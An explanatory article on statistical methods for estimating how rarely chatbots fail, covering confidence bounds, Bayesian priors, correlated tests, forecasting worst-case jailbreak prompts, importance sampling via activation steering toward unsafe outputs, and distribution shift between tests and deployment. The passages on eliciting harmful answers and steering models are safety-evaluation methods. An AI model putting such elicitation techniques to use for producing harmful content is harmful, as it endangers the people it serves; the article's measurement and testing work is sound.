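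Chatbots can be tested faster, because many copies can run at once and prompts don't have to arrive in real time. Butler and Finelli show that if a system handles only one input a day in use, but a test takes a tenth of a second per input, the expected test time falls to 1.32 years. They considered this irrelevant to flight control, where a computer handles ten or more inputs a second. They also point out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. This is the main obstacle for AI tests that rely on human graders.

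Fixing failures as they appear doesn't avoid the problem. In one program from an experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after programmers had removed one bug to 0.0008 after they had removed six. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this trend and estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini add that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time. Similarly, a chatbot retrained after a failed test is a new system, so its count of clean tests starts again at zero.

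Engineers also add backups, such as a filter on a chatbot's output. Suppose the chatbot writes something harmful on 1 prompt in 1,000, and the filter misses 1 harmful output in 1,000. If the two fail independently, harmful text reaches a user once in a million prompts. But an unusually disguised prompt may get past both, and in the worst case the filter misses everything harmful the chatbot writes, so the combined rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. By the rule of three, directly confirming a combined rate below one in a million takes about 3 million prompts without a failure.

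Butler and Finelli conclude that testing can't establish such extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini agree, and suggest designing the surroundings so that nobody depends on reliability that high. They cite British nuclear industry guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, which is feasible for many AI systems. To estimate much lower rates, some researchers extrapolate from less extreme outcomes, which requires further assumptions.

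### Using what people knew before the test

The strong prior beliefs needed here are hard to state honestly. People can rarely justify a complete probability distribution over failure rates, and filling in the gaps may add unintended optimism. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, an assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend, considers every prior that fits them, and reports the least favourable answer.

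Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. A RAND Corporation study had calculated that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ is about 275 million.

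Suppose that, before any road test, an assessor is 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. The least favourable prior gives probability 0.9 to the car only just meeting this target. It gives the remaining 0.1 to a rate just above the human one, because a car with that rate is more likely to pass the test than any other car that is too dangerous. The prior odds that the car is safe enough are therefore 9 to 1. To reach 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, the road test has to multiply the prior odds by 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

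Conservative Bayesian inference is thus a likelihood-ratio calculation in which the assessor's beliefs determine the two rates. It prevents the assessor from hiding an optimistic assumption in the shape of the prior. But the reduction of 206 million miles comes entirely from the assessor's 90% confidence, which other people may dispute. As Zhao and colleagues point out, clean miles also can't support any rate better than the original target, because nothing the assessor stated beforehand gives a reason to believe in one.

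The same 520 clean prompts can therefore lead to quite different statements, depending on what the tester adds to them.

| Method | What the tester has to add | Statement after 520 clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound | A confidence level | The rate is below 0.57%, with 95% confidence |
| Likelihood ratio | A feared rate of 0.1% and a rival of 0.05% | The odds of the feared rate have fallen by 23% |
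| Uniform prior | The belief that all rates are equally probable | The rate is below 0.1% with probability 41% |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | A justified 90% confidence that the rate is at most 0.01% | The rate is below 0.1% with probability at least 93% |

All four methods also assume that the model stays the same throughout the test, that the failure rate is constant, and that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, the bound of 0.57% applies only to those it can catch, and the bound on all failures is about 0.72%. The results concern the test distribution Q, so applying them elsewhere also requires an assumption linking Q to real use. Finally, the methods assume that the tests are independent, which is often false for published benchmarks.

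### When the tests are not independent

Prompts built from the same template give less information than the same number of unrelated prompts, as with the arithmetic problems described earlier. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. With 25 prompts per cluster and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. A run of 500 such prompts without a failure therefore counts as about 147 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.6% to about 2%.

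Kaur warns that the design effect describes the variance of an estimate and is only a rough guide to the chance of a clean run. A better approach uses a *beta-binomial* model, in which each cluster has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. Suppose a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is tested on 20 clusters of 25 prompts. If the prompts were independent, it would pass all 500 tests 61% of the time. With a correlation of 0.1 within clusters, using the effective sample size of 147 gives 86%, while the beta-binomial model gives 78%. Clustering does make a clean run less informative, but the effective sample size overstates the loss in this example.

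A tester who draws entries independently from a log doesn't need this correction, even if the log is full of near-duplicates, because the draws are still independent.

Testers may also be unsure whether their tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended conservative Bayesian inference to cover this doubt, and found that a long clean run can eventually *reduce* confidence in a system. In their model, each test fails with probability x, and a failure is followed by another failure with probability λ. The probability of n clean tests is

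(1 − x) · [ 1 − x(1 − λ)/(1 − x) ]ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals x, the tests are independent and the expression becomes (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is 1, the system either passes every test or fails every test, and the expression is 1 − x for any n. With x at 1 in 10,000, such a system has a 99.99% chance of passing a million tests. A system that fails independently once in 100,000 tests has only about a 0.005% chance of doing so. A million clean results are therefore far more likely from the first system, even though its failure rate is ten times as high.

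Salako and Zhao give two ordinary reasons why successes might not reflect a reliable system. The test cases may be easier than typical cases, or the check on the outputs may miss failures. Someone who gives these possibilities even a small probability at the start will, after enough tests without a failure, think them more likely than the possibility that a good system has been extremely lucky.

The exception is a system that may have no faults, because a fault-free system would pass every test. Salako and Zhao use the example of a nuclear reactor's protection software, simple enough that an assessor is 70% confident it is fault-free. Passed tests then never reduce the worst-case confidence, but they can't raise it to certainty. If the assessor also gives a 10% probability to the tests tending to fail together, the confidence levels off at about 87.5%, because a fault-free system and a system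 whose tests all pass together produce the same results.

Salako and Zhao don't make this exception for self-driving cars, since nobody can expect their software to be faultless. In their car example, a few failures can leave the assessor more confident in the end than a perfect record would. A failure between successes can't happen if the outcomes are completely dependent on each other, so it rules out the worst explanation for the successes. The assessor's confidence can then approach certainty, although the cars must first drive many more miles for each additional failure.

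## Can a sample say anything about failures too rare to appear in it?

A run of n tests without a failure gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, but a tester may want an estimate of the rate itself. For a rare failure, plain random sampling makes this very expensive. If the failure rate is F, the standard error as a fraction of F is approximately

1 / √(nF)

where nF is the number of failures the tester can expect to see. Getting this down to 10% takes about 100 failures, and at a rate of 1 in a million that means 100 million draws. The grader also has to be extraordinarily good. If it wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 100,000, it will add about 1,000 false alarms to the 100 real failures.

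With far fewer draws, the tester will usually see no failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies this problem in language models, following earlier work on computer vision. Wu and Hilton point out that such a sample can hardly distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Several methods give more information from the same number of draws, but each requires an assumption that plain sampling doesn't.

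### The chance of a new kind of failure

Suppose a tester reads 10,000 transcripts and sorts the failures into kinds, such as revealing another user's data or inventing a dose for a medicine. Twelve of these kinds turn up exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which carries the names of the statistician I. J. Good and of Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next transcript will show a kind of failure that hasn't appeared yet:

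kinds seen exactly once / transcripts read = 12 / 10,000 = 0.12%

To see why kinds of failure seen once are informative about kinds never seen, assume that each transcript shows at most one kind and that the transcripts come in random order. A kind that appears exactly once is then equally likely to appear in any of the 10,000 transcripts. So the expected number of such kinds is 10,000 times the chance that the last transcript shows a kind of failure that the first 9,999 did not. Dividing this expected number by 10,000 gives that chance, and the chance that the next transcript shows a new kind is almost the same.

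This argument needs only independent draws from one fixed distribution and a rule for sorting failures into kinds. Sorting more finely usually produces more kinds that occur only once, which raises the estimate. The count of 12 is also partly luck, and another 10,000 transcripts could easily have given 8 or 16. The 0.12% covers new kinds of failure of any severity, from a new way of getting a date wrong to a new way of helping a poisoner.

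The same reasoning can predict how many new kinds a further sample will contain, but not very far ahead. Suppose that 5 kinds appeared exactly twice, 2 exactly three times, and none more often. For a further sample t times as large as the first, the estimate is

12t − 5t² + 2t³

For another 10,000 transcripts, t is 1 and the formula predicts 9 new kinds. For another 100,000, t is 10 and it predicts 1,620. That is far too many. New kinds were turning up at a rate of about 12 per 10,000 transcripts, and the expected rate can only fall, so the expected total is at most about 120. The formula fails here because high powers of t magnify chance variation in the small counts. Predicting what will happen in a deployment hundreds of times larger than the test therefore requires a stronger assumption.

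### Forecasting from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to predict how bad the worst prompt in a much larger deployment will be. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability p(x), the chance that it draws a harmful answer, instead of grading it pass or fail. Even when every test has passed, p(x) distinguishes a prompt with a chance of one in 10,000 from one with a chance of one in a billion, though a single try of either would probably produce a refusal.

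They begin by converting each elicitation probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, so the conversion leaves the order of the prompts unchanged. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The central assumption is that, for the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test by least squares, and then extend the line. The worst of n prompts should score about as high as the level that one prompt in n exceeds, so they set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

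ψₙ = −(log n + b) / a

(The paper prints this formula with the sign of b reversed.) Converting ψₙ back into a probability gives the forecast.

Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts and, according to the fitted line, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁴. Because the line is straight on this scale, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent by the same proportion, here a third.

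| Number of prompts | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 6.5% (forecast) |

The straight line is expected because of *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of these values approaches one of three types as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the line is approximately straight. But this result describes a limit, so the top ten of 1,000 prompts may not be extreme enough for it to apply.

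For their main test, Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that doesn't refuse requests to write prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They took 100, 500 or 1,000 of these prompts as the evaluation set and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, all from 2024. As a baseline, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the evaluation prompts instead of fitting a line to the top ten.

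The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline, which matters because a low forecast falsely reassures developers. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, compared with 2.4 for the baseline. If that average covers the same forecasts as the first figure, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000.

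Jones and colleagues also forecast *aggregate risk*, the probability that at least one answer in the whole deployment is harmful:

1 − (1 − p(x₁)) · (1 − p(x₂)) · … · (1 − p(xₙ))

Aggregate risk, the chance that at least one prompt elicits a failure, can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the aggregate risk is 63%. Estimates of aggregate risk from 1,000 evaluation prompts were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

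In most of these experiments, the behaviour was one exact sentence containing instructions. A tester can calculate its probability from the model's token probabilities in a single pass, without sampling any answers. But a model can give the same instructions in many other words, so the true chance of a harmful answer is higher. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and looked for a keyword. They tested only substances for which the highest elicitation probability among 100 prompts was below one half. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten. With 100 answers per prompt, a tester would not see the keyword from most prompts whose elicitation probability is well below 1%. Jones and colleagues therefore sampled 500 answers per prompt for substances where fewer than ten prompts had produced the keyword after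 100 answers each.

All these results assume that the evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution (Q equals P). They also cover only deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, because Jones and colleagues had to run the "deployment" to check the forecast. Jones and colleagues expect the line could extend to billions of prompts, but nobody can check that in the same way.

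### When the highest scores leave the line

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the same forecasting method on real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They used prompts marked as toxic and scored each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they fitted the line to the top 50 of 250 prompts, and their forecast of the highest score among 2,050 others was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

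Schwarzer and Niekum identify two assumptions that can fail. The first is that the line stays straight out to the size of the deployment, which isn't true if the scores follow, for example, a normal or log-normal distribution. The second is that the evaluation set contains the kinds of prompt that will score highest in use. A random sample from the right distribution can easily violate this second assumption, because a kind of prompt that turns up in deployment may be too rare to turn up in the test.

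Suppose that, in the example with 1,000 evaluation prompts, 1 prompt in 20,000 uses an odd format that makes the chatbot give a harmful answer half the time. The test has a 95% chance of containing no such prompt, in which case the ten highest scores contain no sign of the format. The forecast for 100,000 prompts is 1.7%, but a deployment of that size would contain about five prompts with an elicitation probability of 50%. A better curve wouldn't help because, as Schwarzer and Niekum argue, no forecaster who sees only common inputs can predict the scores of rare ones if the two are largely unrelated.

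They also explain why forecasts tend to be too high when the line really is straight. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the level that about 1 prompt in 1,000 exceeds. The true share of prompts that exceed it varies from sample to sample, and its average on a logarithmic scale is below 1 in 1,000, so the fitted line climbs too steeply. This may partly explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated about twice as often as they underestimated. Their low rate of underestimates therefore isn't purely a sign of accuracy, since a bias towards high forecasts would also produce it.

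Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecaster. They repeatedly split a set of training inputs into a small "evaluation" part and a large "deployment" part, and fine-tune the model so that the forecast from the first part fits the second. To stop the model from becoming predictable by becoming more dangerous, they only allow updates that lower an input's risk score. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on new inputs, and in a simple grid world with rare traps, by a factor of 14. But the training can only correct the scores of rare inputs that are in the training set, so somebody still has to think of them or collect enough data to include them.

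### Drawing more often where failures are likely

*Importance sampling* doesn't extrapolate at all. The tester draws from a different distribution, the *proposal distribution* R, which contains more of the prompts that are likely to cause failures, and then corrects for having done so. Every failure counts in proportion to how probable its prompt is under Q compared with R:

F̂ = (1/n) · Σ [ Q(xᵢ) / R(xᵢ) ] · g(xᵢ, yᵢ), summed over n draws from R

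If R makes a prompt 5,000 times as probable as Q does, a failure on that prompt counts as 1/5,000 of a failure.

Suppose a filter flags 1 in 10,000 prompts in a company's log as disguised harmful requests. The chatbot fails on 1% of the flagged prompts and never on the others, so its overall failure rate is 1 in a million. The tester draws half of the sample from the flagged prompts and half from the whole log.

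| | Plain sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Draws | 100,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged prompts among them | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Failures | about 100 | about 100 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Estimated failure rate | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

Both estimates have a standard error of about 10%, but importance sampling needs only 1/5,000 as many draws. However, it requires knowledge of where the failures are, which in this example comes from the filter and may be incomplete.

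Suppose the chatbot also fails every time on a kind of prompt that the filter misses, and that this kind makes up 3 in every million entries. The true failure rate is now 4 in a million. About 10,000 of the 20,000 draws come from the whole log, so there is a 97% chance that none of them is of the missed kind. The tester will then report 1 in a million again, with a standard error that still looks like 10%. In the other 3% of cases, the sample contains such a prompt, and its weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 100 in a million, or 25 times the true rate.

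The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible samples is exactly right. Yet almost every sample gives an estimate that is a quarter of the true value, and the tester cannot detect the error from the sample. If the tester had drawn only flagged prompts, the estimate would be too low however many draws they made. Importance sampling is unbiased only if R gives some probability to every prompt that could cause a failure, and it is reliable in practice only if R gives those prompts enough probability for them to turn up in the sample.

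### A deliberately unsafe copy of the model

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to a model's outputs to estimate the elicitation probability of one fixed prompt. Their proposal distribution is a less safe version of the same model, which they make by *activation steering*. They record the model's activations (its internal numbers) while it processes unsafe and safe examples, and take the difference between the two averages. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations as the model writes makes harmful answers more likely.

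Testers then weight each harmful answer from the steered model by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. They can calculate both from the token probabilities if they have access to the model's parameters. To keep the two models from differing too much, Angell and colleagues mix the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switch to the original model after the first few tokens. They use a tenth of the prompts to choose these settings and the strength of the steering.

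Angell and colleagues used 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without tricks to get around the models' refusals. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it wrote only its most likely answer to each. When it wrote 10,000 random answers to each, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. With 1,000 answers per request from the steered model, importance sampling gave estimates that mostly agreed with those from the 10,000 plain samples. They put the overall saving at a factor of 10 to 20.

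This is good evidence only for probabilities that 10,000 samples can measure. A harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 turns up about once in that many samples, and Angell and colleagues left out requests that never produced a harmful answer. The comparison therefore can't confirm their far lower estimates, such as one of 5 × 10⁻¹² for the model Phi-4.

Angell and colleagues also found that small changes in wording have large effects. Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about 1 in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst of 25 ordinary rewrites. They then used a random 30% of the rewritten requests to predict the worst-case risk on the other 70%. The predictions were good, but this was an easy test of prediction for new requests, because each request had 25 rewrites and nearly every request in the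 70% also had other versions in the 30%.

A more demanding check needs many more samples. For *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) drew 50 million responses to each of 20 WildChat prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that takes little compute to run. They searched these billion responses for seven simple features, such as a swear word, a Chinese character or the word "goblin". From the results they built 21 tasks, in which the probability of the feature appearing ranges from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The benchmark measures how closely a method can imitate the model's own rare responses, and how much compute it uses.

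None of the methods combined low compute with realistic responses. Instructing the model to show the feature, or steering it, took little compute but gave responses quite unlike the ones the model would have produced by itself. Steering worked on 12 of the tasks but failed completely on the other 9, because it didn't produce the feature often enough. It never succeeded with mentions of goblins or of ChatGPT. Angell and colleagues may have had an easier case, since researchers already knew how to steer a model away from refusing requests.

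Xun and colleagues also used the imitations for importance sampling, with 960 responses per estimate. Even the better prompt-based methods were wrong by a factor of about 20 to 90 on average. The best method without further adjustments, which fine-tuned the model on real examples of the feature, was wrong by a factor of about four. The errors followed the same pattern as those from the overlooked prompts in the earlier example. Where 960 responses were enough to cover the feature's different forms, the median estimate was only 7% too low. Elsewhere, the estimates were mostly too low, and the underestimates were larger where coverage was worse.

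Fine-tuning took about 4 million runs of the model per task. The rarest event in the benchmark has a probability of 1 in 100,000, so 4 million plain samples would contain about 40 examples of it and give a relative standard error of about 16%. For estimating these probabilities alone, plain sampling would therefore have been a better use of the compute. Importance sampling is worthwhile when someone already has a good proposal distribution, or when the event is so rare that even millions of samples would contain hardly any examples.

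### Estimates without a single failure

Importance sampling still has to find some failures. Wu and Hilton therefore compared it with a method that doesn't need to find any, using three very small language models and prompts made of random tokens. Each method had to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction for the next word. Wu and Hilton chose tokens that came top between once in 100,000 and once in a billion prompts. They established the true rates with more than 4 billion runs, but they gave each method only 65,536 runs to estimate them.

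The alternative method works with the activations just before the model chooses a token. It splits the activations from each run into two parts, one that points towards the token in question and one that contains everything else. It then combines the first part from every run with the second part from every other run. This turns 65,536 real runs into over 4 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the token even if none of the real runs did. The method requires the further assumption that the two parts are independent. Wu and Hilton constructed them to be uncorrelated, which is a weaker property.

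In their comparison, importance sampling was more accurate than this method, and both did better than plain sampling. However, before scoring the methods, they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those probabilities in a real application. They found that, without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and the method based on independence overestimated probabilities, especially for these tokens.

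Parulekar and Liu propose a third method, which divides one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones, just as a 1-in-a-million event is about as likely as 20 coin tosses all landing heads. They start with a set of activations, keep those that come closest to producing the token, make varied copies of them, and repeat until the copies produce it. They then estimate the probability by multiplying together the fractions kept in each round. To make realistic copies, they have to assume a probability distribution for the activations, and some estimates were much too low where that distribution fitted badly.

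The best method depended on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. When both errors counted about equally, the new method did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the method based on independence could do best because its estimates were usually too high. A tester deciding whether a product is safe enough to release may reasonably prefer overestimates, but should then report the figure as cautious, not as a best estimate.

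Wu and Hilton give an example in which searching for failures is hopeless and only a premise about the system's internal workings can help. Their hypothetical model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled number of 256 binary digits. Nobody could find an input that gives one particular hash, so importance sampling would return zero. But anyone who treats the output as random can estimate its probability at about 2⁻²⁵⁶. People can trust this estimate because cryptographers have found no patterns in the function that would matter here in more than twenty years of looking. The corresponding premise for language models, that parts of their activations are independent, has much weaker support, and the overestimates that Parulekar and Liu found suggest that it fails for the rarest events.

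## Do results on test inputs carry over to real use?

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 prompts at random from the company's log and the chatbot passes all of them. By the rule of three, its failure rate on the log is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Suppose also that the chatbot fails on every prompt in Swahili, but only 1 log entry in 100,000 is in Swahili. The test then has a 97% chance of containing no Swahili prompts. If the company later signs a contract with a Kenyan phone network, and 60% of prompts after the launch are in Swahili, the chatbot will fail at least 60% of the time.

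The tester's bound was correct, since the failure rate on the log was below 0.1%. But it applied to the test distribution Q, and the new customers' prompts come from the deployment distribution P. Kaur points out that, in general, all the failures may lie in a region of inputs that has almost no probability under Q and almost all of it under P. Finding no failures under Q therefore puts no upper limit on the failure rate under P unless the tester adds a *linking assumption*, a premise that connects the two rates. A larger sample helps only if Q includes that region. With 300,000 draws the tester would probably have found the Swahili failures, but if the log had contained no Swahili, no number of draws would have found them.

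### Two assumptions that give a bound

One possible linking assumption is that no prompt is more than C times as probable in use as in the test, so that P(x) ≤ C · Q(x) for every prompt x. Multiplying both sides by p(x), the probability that x produces a failure, and adding up over all prompts gives

F(P) ≤ C · F(Q)

where F(P) and F(Q) are the failure rates in use and in the test. With no failures in 3,000 prompts and a ratio of at most 10, the failure rate in use is below 10 × 0.1%, or 1%. In the Swahili example the ratio is 60,000, and the formula gives a useless bound of 6,000%.

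The other assumption limits the *total variation distance* between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of prompts:

D = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summed over all prompts x

Even if every prompt that became more common always fails, the failure rate can rise by at most D, so

F(P) ≤ F(Q) + D

If D is at most 5%, the same 3,000 clean prompts give a bound of 5.1%.

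| Clean prompts | Bound under Q | Bound under P if the ratio is at most 10 | Bound under P if D is at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 5.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 5.001% |

Under the ratio assumption, more testing lowers the bound proportionally. Under the distance assumption, the bound never falls below D, so the tester can't claim a failure rate below 1% without knowing that D is under 1%. But the ratio assumption fails completely if users send even one prompt that had no chance of appearing in the test. The tester can combine the two by assuming that the ratio is at most 10 for all but 0.5% of use. In the worst case, every prompt in that 0.5% fails, and the bound is 1% + 0.5%, or 1.5%.

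Both bounds also depend on p(x) being the same in the test and in use. If the company rewrites the system prompt after the test, or the search tool starts returning different pages, the same user message can have a different chance of producing a failure.

### How could anyone know that P is close to Q?

If Q is literally the log, both assumptions are false, because most of tomorrow's prompts will be worded differently from every log entry. The tester has to treat the log as a sample from a wider distribution of prompts that users might have sent, which nobody can write down.

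The tester can still sort prompts into groups and compare each group's share of the log with its share of use. Suppose medical questions rise from 5% of the log to 10% of use. The group's ratio is 2, but this is an average, and questions about one newly approved drug may have become a thousand times as common. A group's ratio can never exceed the largest ratio for a prompt in it, and grouping can only hide differences that contribute to D. Comparing groups therefore gives lower limits on C and D, so the tester can refute a linking assumption this way but can't establish one, which would require upper limits. Before release, the tester can't make the comparison at all, because there are no prompts from P yet.

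The way a company releases a product sometimes supports the assumption. Suppose paying customers sent a tenth of the logged prompts, and the company gives the new model only to them. If they keep writing as they did before, no prompt can be more than ten times as probable in use as it was in the log. That condition is still an assumption, but it is a better basis for a ratio of 10 than a guess.

Let P(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities of prompt x in use and in the test. The test failure rate carries over to real use under a weaker assumption, that P(x)/Q(x) averages 1 over the failures that Q would produce. In general, the failure rate in use equals the failure rate in the test multiplied by this average, provided that Q gives some probability to every prompt that can cause a failure. A thousandfold rise in questions about a football tournament therefore wouldn't increase the failure rate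 if the chatbot answers them all safely. Nobody can calculate the average before release, but a developer can estimate it afterwards by dividing the failure rate in use by the failure rate in the test.

### Validity conditions for benchmarks

Psychologists face a similar problem when they use intelligence test scores to decide whom to hire. They judge validity by whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation of the score. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) apply this approach to machine learning in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. They argue that a benchmark score supports a conclusion only together with stated assumptions, and that each further step requires more assumptions. The table lists four of the five steps they discuss, with the chatbot added as an example.

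| Inference | Example | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The chatbot fails on fewer than 0.1% of prompts in the log | The test data are independent of the model; the draws are independent and from one distribution; there are enough of them |
| Extrapolation | It fails about as rarely on the Kenyan customers' prompts | Performance is stable across related problems and distributions; the score is informative about other relevant measures |
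| Conceptualization | It is a safe chatbot | The test captures the essential parts of the task; the data represent its different kinds of case; the measure reflects success |
| Decision | The company should release it | The decision rule reflects the costs and benefits, is fair to different groups and has no harmful wider effects |

Random sampling helps with some of the conditions for generalization but does almost nothing for the others. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Freiesleben and Zezulka expect researchers to weaken their conclusions when the evidence for a condition is poor.

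In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark on which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They followed the original collection method as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test set, but their ranking hardly changed. Newer models lost less accuracy than older ones, which is evidence against the explanation that researchers had tuned their models to the old test set over the years. Recht and colleagues instead attributed the drop to small differences in how the images were collected. Even a deliberate attempt to reproduce the original distribution produced one on which the models did clearly worse.

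Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better, but not about how often a model will make mistakes on other images. AI safety requires both kinds of claim, because a company that knows its new chatbot is safer than the old one may still not know whether it is safe enough. The stability of rankings for image classifiers also doesn't show that rankings by safety are stable.

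Another problem is that ImageNet's usual measure counts an answer as correct if any of five guesses is right, so a program shown a miniature schnauzer gets full marks for guessing "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan". *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications that criticize benchmarks and lists, among the systemic flaws, doubts about whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

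### Attack benchmarks and ordinary prompts

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of conversations with chatbots. The first measure of similarity was based on shared words, with more weight given to unusual ones, and the second on numerical representations of meaning. Prompts from the benchmarks had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second. Their similarity to the user queries was about a third of that, at 0.057 and 0.055.

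Some of this gap is expected, because people ask chatbots about so many things that two ordinary queries often have little in common either. Kaur also measured the distances between whole sets of prompts and found that the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the user queries. These measures make it hard to defend the assumption that AdvBench prompts are representative of ordinary ones, but none of them gives a value for C or D, so we can't use them to turn a clean result on AdvBench into a bound for real use.

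Few people would defend the claim that attack benchmarks resemble ordinary use, since their designers want prompts that resemble attacks. Kaur accepts that LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly shows ordinary use, and that a benchmark could be far from that and still close to what attackers send. Checking this would take a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. Kaur thinks building one matters more than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

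### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer with its own logs can choose a Q that should be much closer to P, and can check the results after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI with the company's models, using a method they call *deployment simulation*, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

Williams and colleagues begin with conversations that users had with an earlier model. They pick a user's message at random, delete everything after it, and have the new model write the next reply. A language model then grades the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine mostly concern honesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. The share of replies that the grader flags in each category is the forecast for that category. After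 release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues left out users who don't allow their data to be used for improving models, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software. These exclusions apply to both the forecasts and the rates after release, so the results cover only part of ChatGPT's use.

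Because the same grader scores both the replays and real use, its mistakes also mostly cancel. If it misses half of all harassment in each, those misses won't show up as an error in the forecast. The comparison tests whether flagged replies are as common in real use as in the replays, but not whether the grader flags the right ones.

### How good were the forecasts?

OpenAI's usual safety tests include "challenging prompts", real prompts selected because earlier models handled them badly. Williams and colleagues compared how well simulation and these prompts predicted whether a kind of disallowed content would become more or less common. When the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts.

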